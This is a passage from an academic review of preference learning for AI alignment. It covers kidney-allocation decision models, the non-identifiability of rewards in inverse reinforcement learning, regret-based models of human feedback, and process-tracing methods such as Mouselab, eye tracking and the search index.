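The choices came from a 2024 study by Boerstler and colleagues. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant, using about 383 choices per person in the first dataset and 330 in the second. They trained each model on 70% of the choices, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. They also simulated five decision-makers with known rules, each making 1,000 choices. The table gives average accuracy on the test choices.

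| Model | Dataset 1 (15 people) | Dataset 2 (40 people) | Simulated (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.89 | 0.88 | Not run |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For real people, the two-stage model did about as well as logistic regression. The gap of 0.01 in the second dataset is small compared with a standard deviation of 0.05. This counters the worry that making a model easier to read must make it less accurate. It doesn't show that the two-stage model is closer to how people decide, because logistic regression predicts about as well using straight lines in place of curves.

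The data also left little room for curves to predict better than straight lines. In the first dataset, a curve through three values can differ from a straight line only by making one of the two steps larger. Dawes showed that models can get such details wrong and still predict well when more of each attribute is always better or always worse.

The paper's main example is a participant called P4. In the model fitted to P4's choices, dependents and alcohol consumption mattered most, and past crimes hardly mattered. Having one dependent rather than none counted far more than having two rather than one. Life gained made a difference only when a patient had no dependents. This description is specific and believable, and it resembles what some interviewees said about their own reasoning. But the two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's test choices and logistic regression predicted 76%, a difference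 of two or three choices in each test set of roughly 115.

Researchers could check the description against other evidence, for example by showing P4 the curves and asking whether they were right. Cousins and colleagues leave such user studies to future work, even though they argue for this kind of model on the grounds that users can recognise and evaluate its reasoning. They also had response times, but used them only for the drift-diffusion model. In that model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, which gives both a choice and a response time. Nobody tested whether P4 answered faster when a patient's having dependents decided the choice, as you might expect if P4 checked dependents first and often stopped there.

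The simulated decision-makers are better evidence of fidelity because their rules are known. The two-stage model recovered both cutoffs for the one who adds up points for dependents and long waits. It was also more accurate than logistic regression and the neural network for four of the five simulated decision-makers. So the method can find cutoffs when people use them, at least with 1,000 choices and rules that stay fixed.

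But a model can recover the cutoffs without recovering the steps. Another simulated decision-maker picks the patient who has dependents. If both have them, it picks the one who would gain more life, and if that is also equal, the one who has waited longer. A points system can make the same choices by giving each patient 100 points for having any dependents, 10 for each step of life gained, and 1 for each year of waiting. If there are three levels of life gained and nobody has waited more than nine years, the patient with the higher total is always the one the rule picks. The two-stage formula can therefore reproduce this noncompensatory rule perfectly while representing it as addition. A user who read the curves would correctly learn the order of priorities, but not whether the decision-maker stopped at the first difference or added everything up, which is one of the main things a process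 test is supposed to find out.

### Rules that the formula cannot contain

Some rules don't fit the formula. The simulated decision-maker who rewards dependents and long waits also gives one point to whichever patient would gain more years of life. Suppose life gained has three levels, as in the real datasets. To match this rule, the formula would have to make the medium level worth one point more than the low level, and the high level one point more than the medium. The high level would then be worth two points more than the low level, but the rule gives only one. No editing function can reproduce the rule, because the formula scores each patient separately instead of comparing them.

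The closest compromise, measured by squared error in the points, makes each additional level worth two-thirds of a point. The simulated decision-maker adds random noise to the difference in points, so if nothing else differs, it chooses the patient who would gain more life 84% of the time, whether the gap is one level or two. The compromise predicts 75% for a gap of one level and 91% for a gap of two.

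Accuracy would not reveal this error. If the model has learned the other two rules exactly, it favours the right patient in every pair where the true rule favours one. In the remaining pairs the true rule favours neither patient, so nobody could predict the choice. A model with the wrong rule for life gained can therefore be exactly as accurate as the true rule. To expose the error, we could compare how often the decision-maker picks the patient who would gain more life when the gap is one level and when it is two. This requires only choices, so Gul and Pesendorfer could fairly point out that the remedy here is a better outcome test, not a record of the person's thoughts.

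A rule that only counts wins causes more trouble. In the table below, a higher number is better on every attribute.

| Patient | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Someone who tallies would choose B over A, C over B and A over C, each time by two attributes to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so any model that gives each patient a score, including a standard reward model, must get at least one of these pairs wrong. The fifth simulated decision-maker used this kind of tallying, and it was the only one for which the two-stage model didn't beat both logistic regression and the neural network. Cousins and colleagues call their adding-up stage "tallying", but that stage averages edited points, which is a different rule unless every attribute is yes or no.

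The interviews by Keswani and colleagues contain a similar case. Seven of the 20 participants set aside an attribute they considered relevant because the two patients differed only slightly on it. One dismissed a two-year gap in time on the waiting list as small. If a two-year gap never counts, the model must give the same points for two and four years of waiting, and for four and six, so a gap of four years, or even twenty, wouldn't count either. The extended version doesn't help, because it lets the way the model edits a patient depend on that patient's own attributes, while this rule depends on how close the two patients are. The two-stage model can therefore represent some of the rules that interviewees described, such as treating dependents as yes or no, but not others that were about as common.

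The two-stage model still has an advantage over a neural network. When a language model or another opaque system explains its decision, users can't easily confirm that the explanation matches the computation. The two-stage model computes its decisions directly from the curves, so a user who rejects one knows exactly what to change.

### The process people use and the one they would endorse

Even a perfect copy of someone's decision process might be the wrong thing to build. People skip information when they are tired and have biases they would disown. An AI that copied their steps would copy these flaws too, and might apply them to thousands of patients.

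Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, show how hard it is to separate errors from the rest of a person's reasoning. They analysed the choices of 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 kidney allocation decisions over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to these pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. For nearly half the participants, the fitted models also used fewer attributes as the sessions went on.

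That simplification could be due to fatigue, in which case an AI should learn from the early sessions. Or people might have been working out what mattered to them, which would make the later sessions the better guide. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right. A record of look-ups might not show this either. It could show that someone had stopped checking a patient's weight, but they might have stopped because they were tired or because they had decided weight shouldn't count.

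The team responds to the objection by arguing that the target need not be the process people actually use. Cousins and colleagues say their axioms describe an "ideal" process, the one a person would prefer to follow without internal or external constraints. They acknowledge that real choices depart from it, and ask whether ruling out such departures aligns an AI with how people decide or with an idealised version of that process. They see virtues in both. In the position paper, Keswani and colleagues take the firmer view that AI should reflect reasoning that users endorse. Their example is a hiring manager who says that educational diversity matters but whose choices strongly favour graduates of elite universities. They suggest showing the manager the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision.

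This answers the objection, but it also changes the standard for success. Suppose P4 really does treat one dependent and two dependents alike. The interviewee who thought the suffering was enormous in both cases would stand by that rule after reflection. Someone else might use the same threshold because it is quick, and be embarrassed to see it plotted. The same curve would describe both people accurately, but only the first would want an AI to use it. The interviews may also have captured the process participants endorsed more than the one they used, because they were acting as policymakers and many confused the strategy they had used with the policy they would recommend.

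*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a good reason to study how people actually decide, even when the target is the process they would endorse. It treats many shortcuts as sensible uses of limited time and attention, and proposes that AI systems build those limits into their models of people. For example, someone might look only at dependents by their fiftieth kidney decision. A model that ignores fatigue would infer that waiting time is worth almost nothing to them. A model that accounts for fatigue would treat these late choices as weak evidence about waiting time and rely more on the earlier ones. On this view, developers need to understand the shortcut so that they can infer what the person would choose if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed".

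It is hard to know which choices to trust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. But in the repeated kidney decisions, people who took longer were, if anything, slightly less consistent, even after the researchers allowed for how hard each pair was. People can take longer because they are thinking carefully or because they are unsure what they think.

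Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a model that leaves out why someone holds a preference is unlikely to extend it to unfamiliar options in ways the person would endorse. They propose modelling decisions in three steps: the person evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as helpfulness or honesty, works out how to trade these off in the situation at hand, if they can, and then decides. The two-stage kidney model is similar, but it starts from attributes that somebody has already measured. Judging whether an AI's answer is helpful requires working out what the user was trying to do, and a model cannot do that by applying a curve to the answer's length.

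A simple score can still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one of their values off against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Defenders of the outcome test would probably choose similar examples.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also don't think that an AI should always follow the reasoning a person would endorse. Better information and more thought can correct a mistake, but people's values also change in ways that aren't corrections, and people can come to accept harsh circumstances because they have known nothing else. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that any method for filtering out distorted preferences has to bring in judgments about human flourishing and authenticity from outside those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want AI systems to meet standards that suit their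 roles and that the people affected would negotiate. A system that allocates kidneys would follow rules that patients, doctors and the public had agreed on. Any one doctor's reasoning, however faithfully a model captured it, would be one contribution to those rules.

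## The view that preferences cannot be read off choices or processes without assumptions

Building an AI that follows the reasoning a person would endorse means deciding which of that person's choices were mistakes. The last of the three views holds that no one can identify those mistakes from choices or records of the decision process without further assumptions.

Researchers can often work out which decision rule someone used by asking better-chosen questions or recording what the person looked at. Separating what someone wants from how well they pursue it is harder, because even complete data cannot rule out any answer without an assumption about the person's wants or mistakes.

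### Two rules that make the same choices

Suppose each option has three attributes, each either present (1) or absent (0), with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The eight possible options make 28 pairs, and weighted adding and take-the-best pick the same option in every pair. An option that wins on the first attribute gains 4 points and can lose at most 2 + 1 = 3 on the others, so it always has the higher total. If the options tie on the first attribute, the second decides for the same reason, since 2 exceeds 1. The two rules are outcome-equivalent on these options (they predict the same choices), so collecting more choices of this kind won't show which rule a person uses.

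People's error rates can show which rule they use only if we assume something about where errors come from. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who adds up weights would choose (1,0,0) over (0,1,1) only 73% of the time, because the totals are 4 and 3, but would choose (1,1,1) over (0,0,0) 99.9% of the time. Someone who uses take-the-best and errs at a constant rate would be equally accurate on both pairs. But people who use take-the-best might also err more often on the first pair, where two attributes favor the other option.

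Graded attributes make the two rules easier to tell apart. If values run from 0 to 3, take-the-best picks (1,0,0) over (0,3,3), while weighted adding prefers the second option by 9 points to 4. One error-free choice is enough to reject one of these two rules, but not adding in general. As with the points system for kidney patients, steeper weights can make adding agree with take-the-best. With weights of 16, 4 and 1, the first option wins by 16 to 15. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that this fails for attributes that vary continuously, where no numerical score can reproduce take-the-best's ranking. A researcher who wants to reject adding has to limit the possible weights first, perhaps by asking people how much each attribute matters.

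If a record of look-ups shows that someone stopped at the first attribute on which the options differed, that normally suggests take-the-best, a rule that decides on that attribute alone. But if the attributes are yes-or-no, with weights of 4, 2 and 1, someone adding up the weights could also stop after the first attribute gives one option a lead of 4, having noticed that the other two add up to only 3. Stopping early is better evidence of take-the-best when attributes are graded, because the remaining attributes could still reverse a lead of 4 points.

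### Trading one part of a theory for another

Psychologists ran into a general version of this problem in the 1970s, while debating whether the mind stores mental images in a form more like pictures or more like sentences. In 1978, John Anderson argued that behaviour couldn't settle the dispute. A theory of the mind combines a representation with a process that operates on it, and a change to one can make up for a change to the other. If every picture corresponds to exactly one description, a mind that stores descriptions can produce the same behaviour as one that stores pictures, as long as its processes make up for the difference.

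The weights 4, 2 and 1 are the place values of a three-digit binary number, so the option (1,0,1) can be read as binary 101, or 5, which is its weighted total. Take-the-best compares two such numbers digit by digit from the left, while weighted adding compares them as quantities. In the first theory a person stores three separate facts, and in the second a single number, but the difference in process offsets the difference in storage, so both theories predict the same choices.

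The processes might take different amounts of time, but someone who defends the slower-looking theory can assume that its steps are quick. Anderson himself thought that physiological evidence might decide between representations when behaviour couldn't.

In the 1970s, James Townsend showed that timing can be ambiguous too. Suppose a person must check two attributes before choosing. In a serial model, they check one at a time, in either order, taking an average of one second each. In a parallel model, they start on both at once, but with divided attention, so each would take two seconds on average. Once they finish one, the other gets their full attention and takes one more second on average. If the durations vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, the two models predict exactly the same times for the first and second attribute to finish. A parallel model of this kind also predicts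 the steady increase in response time with each extra item that researchers had treated as a sign of serial search.

Townsend and others later designed experiments that can separate serial from parallel models. Suppose a researcher blurs the text of one attribute, then the other, then both. The delays add up if the person processes the attributes one at a time, as in the serial model. In a standard parallel model, the delays overlap, so blurring both adds less time than the sum of the two separate delays. When both models fit the same data, there is good reason to run a different experiment, but the new experiment needs its own linking assumptions. This one assumes that blurring one attribute doesn't affect how the person processes the other.

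### Wants and mistakes

Now suppose a labeller always picks the longer of two chatbot answers. All of these explanations fit:

| What the labeller wants | How the labeller chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate answers | Assumes that the longer answer is more accurate |
| Long answers | Picks what they want most |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the longer answer out of habit |
| Short answers | Picks what they want least |

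How a developer should use the data depends on which explanation they accept. Under the first, they should train the AI to be accurate, even if that makes it brief. Under the second, they should train it to write at length, and under the third, they should throw the data away. It's hard to find anything in the choices that rules out the third explanation, even though it sounds silly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that nothing does. They describe a person as a combination of a reward, R, and a planner, p. The reward gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, biases and errors. The result is a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

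p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows a person's whole policy π and can therefore predict everything the person will do. A reward model with a perfect score on every possible outcome test would be in the same position. The observer must still infer the planner p and the reward R from π. Any reward is compatible with π, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless, so even perfect prediction does not narrow down what the person might want.

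An AI system acting for this person could go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about acting on a corrupted reward signal. A system's shortfall is the gap between its result and the best possible result under a given reward. Whatever the system does, there is some reward for which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall that any system could have under any reward.

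### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't eliminate the labeller who wants short answers but always picks long ones. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

Any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour must be at least as complex as the behaviour itself, give or take a few lines of code, because running the planner on the reward produces that behaviour. A few lines are also enough to turn a description of the behaviour into a planner and reward that fit it. One way is to set a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and add a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they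 do. Another way is to set the reward to zero everywhere and use a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of reward. A third is to flip the sign of the first reward and have the planner pick the action with the lowest immediate reward, which describes someone who always does what they want least. All three "degenerate" explanations are about as simple as an explanation of the behaviour can be.

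A believable explanation probably needs more code, because it has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To separate want from error there, an explanation has to include how much of each price came from the digits and how much from the person's taste, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this takes extra code, but they don't prove it. Their whole argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the believable explanation had the shortest program.

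Another part of the argument doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse both the reward and the planner in the believable explanation, the labeller wants inaccurate answers but systematically aims for the opposite of what they want. The behaviour is the same, and the program is longer only by two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who wants accuracy from someone who hates it and always fails to avoid it.

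One objection is that goals do make behaviour simpler to describe. If a commuter takes a new route whenever a bridge closes, "wants to get to work" summarises many of their route choices. That seems right, and the shortest program for the commuter's behaviour may well have a part that works like a goal. But the program's length is no basis for labelling that part "preference" and the rest "skill and error", or for reading its numbers as attraction rather than aversion.

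People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a plausible want or a reasonable way to pursue it. People don't share all of these assumptions. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

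I don't think this makes preference learning hopeless, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't think so either.

Nearly everyone who tries to infer wants from behaviour makes some assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, includes a planner, which assumes that people usually pick the option they value more and make more errors when the two are close in value. Developers need to know how wrong such an assumption can be before the learned reward becomes misleading.

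### Which gaps are harmless

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act over many steps and infers a reward. These programs usually assume either that the person always acts optimally or that they act noisily, taking better actions more often than worse ones.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that many rewards fit a person's behaviour even when the program's assumption about how the person chooses is correct. If the person acts noisily in the standard way, those rewards all rank the possible policies in the same order, so it makes no difference which one the program learns. If the person acts optimally, the rewards agree on the best policies but usually disagree on how to rank the rest.

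However, this agreement holds only in the environment where the program observed the person. Suppose a driver can take a main road, which is worth 4 to them, or a back road with equal chances of arriving early and getting stuck. One reward gives 10 for arriving early and 0 for getting stuck, and another swaps these values. Both make the back road worth 5 on average, so both predict that the driver will take it. If the chance of arriving early rises to 90%, the back road is worth 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second, so only the first still predicts that the driver will take it.

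Suppose one reward gives 1,005 for arriving early and −995 for the other outcome, and a second reward swaps these values. With a 50% chance of arriving early, the back road is still worth 5 under both. If the chance rises to 51%, it is worth 25 under the first and −15 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, some rewards that fitted equally well before are as far apart as they can be.

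The same happens if the learned reward is used with a different discount rate, which is how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Suppose a person values a reward one step later at 90% of its size. Adding a bonus of 90 for entering a room and a penalty of 100 on the next step changes nothing for them, because the later penalty counts as 90 and cancels the bonus. For a system that values the later step at 99%, the penalty counts as 99, so the same additions make entering the room worth 9 less.

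Common sense rules out some of these rewards, since few drivers enjoy getting stuck. But that is a normative assumption, which we could not have learned by watching the driver at even odds. Asking the driver to choose between arriving early and getting stuck would also help, because Skalse and Abate's result concerns what one kind of data leaves undetermined.

### Which errors about people are harmful

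The assumed planner is never exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the planner are safe. If the program assumes that people act optimally, no errors are safe. If it assumes that people's choices contain the standard kind of noise, it can get the amount of noise wrong and still rank all policies correctly.

A program that only needs to find the best policy has more leeway. It can assume the standard noise and still succeed with anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often, such as someone who is careless but usually right. The labeller who wants accuracy but picks the longer answer even when it is less accurate does not meet this condition, because their most frequent choice on those pairs is the wrong one. Random errors are therefore much less of a problem than systematic ones.

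Errors about the discount rate, or about how actions lead to outcomes, are worse. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies the same way. Even a tiny error of either kind can put the learned reward about 0.5 or more from the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, concludes that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the inferred reward.

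These results are worst cases over all possible rewards, so they rule out guarantees, but it takes experiments to find out how often inferring preferences fails. Some of the worst cases are also unlikely. Skalse and Abate prove that very small differences in behaviour can correspond to very different rewards, but they point out that their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything. Restricting the possible rewards can also help. For instance, if only one event has any value, the discount rate no longer affects which policy is best.

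### Judging the result or the decision

Training a reward model on people's comparisons requires an assumption about how people judge what they see. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two such assumptions for people who watch pairs of short clips of an AI system moving around.

The usual assumption is that people add up the reward collected during each clip and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead respond to regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is:

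regret = value of the start − (reward during the clip + value of the end)

The value of a position is the total reward someone could still collect from there by acting optimally. Suppose a vehicle starts four steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives, so the starting value is −4. In one clip, it moves two steps closer. It collects −2 and ends at a position worth −2, so the clip's regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. In the other clip, it moves two steps away. It also collects −2 but ends at a position worth −6, so the clip's regret is 4. The summed-reward model predicts that people will split evenly between the clips, while the regret model predicts that 98% will prefer the first.

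Knox and colleagues also ask whether each model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited comparisons generated by the model would be enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Clips that contain only optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show the best actions in every position.

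The summed-reward model can fail in several ways, one of which is that comparisons may not reveal whether a gamble is worth taking. For example, a safe action might be worth 0, while a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who judges clips by summed reward without error prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so their comparisons are the same. Errors could in principle distinguish the two cases, because their frequency depends on the size of the prize. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, changing the prize from 9 to 11 alters the choice between winning and playing safe only about once in 10,000 comparisons.

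Another failure affects tasks that can end early. If every step has a reward of −1, adding 2 changes it to +1, so the best policy changes from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it. But comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same, because both totals rise by the same amount. If each clip contains only one step, as in the best-known work on language models, summed-reward comparisons provide no information about the discount rate.

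Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching participants a delivery game in which a van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for hitting a sheep. They analysed 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction penalty (lower is better) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These penalties correspond to assigning a typical choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so the regret model did better but left a lot unexplained. It also led to near-optimal driving more often when training sets were small, though both models did well with large ones.

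In this experiment, the researchers avoided Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by telling participants what to want. Once the reward is fixed, participants' choices can show how they judge clips. The researchers also excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, taking this as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention. That's sensible in a game with published scores, but ordinary life has none, and deciding there that someone misunderstood rather than wanted something odd is the kind of normative assumption at issue.

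The identifiability proof has a similar limit because it assumes that people judge by regret and can't show that they do. If they do, which requires them to recognise optimal actions, the best policies can be identified from their comparisons.

### Changing people to fit the model

If people don't match the model's assumption, a developer could improve the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach, using the same delivery game, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

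In one experiment, researchers displayed each clip's summed reward or its regret, without telling participants to use it. Each display moved people's preferences towards the model based on the quantity shown. Displaying either quantity isn't practical outside a game, because it requires already knowing the reward. In another experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and to judge by it, with ten people in each group. This training also moved preferences towards the corresponding model. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant for some models and settings but not others.

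When people were trained to use regret, the rewards learned from their answers produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from untrained people's answers. But training people to use summed reward led to comparatively poor results, even though their answers fitted the summed-reward model better. So a preference model can describe people's judgments more accurately and still be worse for inferring what they want.

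The training also carried over only partly to a new task. Participants learned in the delivery game and then judged clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. Those trained on summed reward still followed it, but those trained on regret were no closer to the regret model than untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause, since regret is harder to work out and this group reported more difficulty focusing.

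They describe their aim as changing how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward. This is a reasonable description of the game, where the instructions set the reward, but it would be harder to check with real labellers. If a labeller learns to reward good decisions over lucky outcomes and starts preferring different answers, they may be expressing the same values more clearly or have adopted new ones. The labeller would now be following the model's steps simply because someone had taught them to, so a process test wouldn't help much either.

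The differences between these models matter mainly for behaviour that involves several steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most training of language models from human feedback has treated each answer as a single step, where the differences largely disappear. They expect their methods to become more useful as developers train language models on longer tasks.

### What process records can add

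Process records can rule out planners whose steps don't match what the person did. If an eye tracker shows that the labeller who picks longer answers barely reads them, that counts against any explanation in which the labeller checks each claim and happens to find the longer answer better. But it doesn't distinguish a labeller who wants long answers from one who wants accurate answers and uses length as a shortcut, because both would compare the lengths and pick the longer answer.

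Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is about actions, but it also applies if we count every glance, pause and spoken word as an action. For any reward, there is still a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly the recorded glances, pauses and choices. A linking assumption, such as that people look longer at what matters to them, rules out many of these planners. But someone might also look longer at an attribute because it is confusing, or because they are trying not to rely on it.

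A researcher could tell a labeller who chose a longer answer that it contained a serious error, and see whether they switched. If they did, most people would conclude that the labeller had wanted accuracy all along. That conclusion is probably right, but it relies on the normative assumption that what people choose with better information is closer to what they want.

This problem matters when an AI system is supposed to do better than the person it learned from, or to act for them in situations they have never faced, because someone then has to decide which parts of the person's behaviour to copy and which to correct. A developer who only wants to predict the labeller's next choice can ignore it, because the policy is enough for that.

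A natural way to decide is to ask the person, as Keswani and colleagues suggested for the hiring manager who favoured elite universities. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of treating such answers as final, because people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. A record of look-ups might show that the manager always checks the university first. The manager might call that a bad habit or say that it reflects what they care about. Either way, the developer would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation or the hiring record.

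## What process tracing shows about how people combine attributes

Records of what people look up and where they look can show how they search before they choose, but can't establish what they want without further assumptions. Psychologists have collected such records since the 1970s. Their clearest finding is that the same person searches differently when there are more options, less time or a different question to answer. Working out someone's decision rule from their search is much harder.

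### Mouselab, eye trackers and thinking aloud

Mouselab is a computer program that shows participants a table of hidden boxes and records which ones they open and for how long. A box stays open only while the cursor is in it, so participants see one piece of information at a time. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, an early version of a 1988 article, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) used Mouselab to study choices between gambles. They estimated that moving between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second, so the pace of search should depend mainly on how long people take to decide where to look next.

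Opening boxes in Mouselab takes more effort than glancing at a page, which may change how people search. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, describe earlier Mouselab experiments in which some participants opened all the boxes in sequence, memorized the contents and then decided. For these participants, the log of opened boxes mostly reflects the order in which they read the table. Kim and colleagues instead showed all the information at once and used an eye tracker. Of the roughly eight looks at a gamble during a choice, 3.6 were returns to a number the participant had already seen.

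A Mouselab table also shows people which attributes to consider. *The role of process data in the development and testing of process models* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011) describes a method that avoids this. Participants get a bare description of a problem and have to ask for anything else they want to know. People facing risky decisions often don't ask for probabilities and instead look for ways to control the outcome. A table that lists probabilities may therefore prompt them to use an attribute they would otherwise have ignored.

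An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eyes, films the reflections and calculates where the person is looking. Gaze is informative because people see only about 1% of the visual field in sharp detail and have to move their eyes to see the rest clearly. The eyes typically jump three to six times a second and rest in between for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds (Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans, 2022, *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*). But people can notice something at the edge of their vision without looking at it, and can look at a number without using it. Conspicuous objects also draw the eyes, and Wedel and colleagues report that such visual features affect attention about as strongly as the instructions people receive.

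In think-aloud studies, researchers first let participants practise on an unrelated task, remind them to keep talking if they fall silent, and avoid asking them to explain their thoughts. A transcript can include a goal or a remark that a difference is too small to matter, which a log of mouse or eye movements can't. But people can't report steps they aren't aware of. Mouselab and eye trackers don't depend on awareness, but they record only which information people take in, so researchers have to infer how people combine it.

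### What the search index measures

In 1976, the psychologist John Payne introduced a simple measure of search that researchers still use. It counts moves between attributes of the same option (within-option moves) and moves between options on the same attribute (within-attribute moves).

search index = (within-option moves − within-attribute moves) / (within-option moves + within-attribute moves)

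Someone who makes 12 within-option moves and 4 within-attribute moves has an index of (12 − 4) / (12 + 4) = 0.5. The index ranges from −1 (only within-attribute moves) to +1 (only within-option moves). Moves that change both the option and the attribute don't count.

People can do weighted adding one option at a time or one attribute at a time, although researchers have often taken a high index as a sign of weighted adding and a low one as a sign of take-the-best or elimination by aspects. In the earlier example, two AI answers were rated on accuracy, clarity and brevity, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and B's total of 37 beat A's 35. One person might work out A's total and then B's. Another might note that A leads by 1 on accuracy (worth 3 points), while B leads by 2 on clarity (worth 4) and by 1 on brevity (worth 1), which also puts B ahead by 2.

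Suppose both people open each of the six boxes once and always move to a neighbouring box. The person who finishes one answer before starting the other makes four within-option moves and one within-attribute move, for an index of 0.6. The person who compares attributes makes two within-option moves and three within-attribute moves, for an index of −0.2. They use the same weights and information and make the same choice.

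The size of the table also affects the index. If someone opens boxes at random in a table of two options and six attributes, each box shares its option with five others and its attribute with one. The index averages about (5 − 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.67. With six options and two attributes, it averages about −0.67. So when a researcher adds options to a table, the index can fall even if people still decide the same way. Ulf Böckenholt and Linda Hynan criticised the index in 1994 for ignoring the size of the table and proposed a replacement, which Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues described in 2011 as the preferred measure.

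Search also depends on the format of the information. Ettlin and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which James Bettman and Pradeep Kakkar gave some people a separate booklet for each brand and others a separate booklet for each attribute. Both groups mostly searched the way their booklets were organized. Searching the other way meant changing booklets after every fact. In a later study by Eloise Coupey, 94% of the people who could take notes used an option-by-option strategy, compared with 40% of those who couldn't. Some people who search by attribute may therefore be willing to trade attributes off but unable to keep all the numbers in their heads.

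It would help to see what the index looks like when the researcher already knows the rule. Ryan-Lortie, Pelletier and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making*, came close to this by teaching 39 people the dollar values of invented objects, each with an upper part (A, B or C) and a lower part (x, y or z). In one condition, each part had its own value and an object was worth the sum. In the other, only the combination had a value:

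| Upper part | Cheaper combination | Dearer combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Ax, $7 | Ay, $42 |
| B | By, $14 | Bz, $35 |
| C | Cz, $21 | Cx, $28 |

Adding up values for the parts cannot reproduce this order, because y would have to be worth more than x, z more than y, and x more than z. Participants had to recognise each object as a whole.

When participants then chose between pairs of objects, the index averaged 0.27 if they had to add and 0.43 if they had to recognise combinations. The difference came from moves between objects, which were more common when people had to add (1.95 per choice, against 1.33). So the direction of search gives some information about how people evaluate options. But both averages were positive, and the index varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a researcher could infer little from one person's index alone about which task that person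 was doing.

Kerstholt (1990) noted that linear models predicted people's choices well, while studies of how people search for information stressed nonlinear rules. One explanation is that researchers were wrong to assume that search patterns reveal decision rules. Another, which could also be true, is that linear models can predict well even when people don't decide linearly, as Dawes's results imply.

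The boxes people skip are often better evidence of how they combine attributes than the order in which they open the rest. Someone who never learns how clear an answer is can't trade its clarity off against its accuracy without guessing. Weighted adding normally requires the same information about every option, whereas elimination by aspects leaves some options only partly examined. Payne and colleagues therefore also measured how unevenly people divided their time among options and attributes.

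### More options and less time

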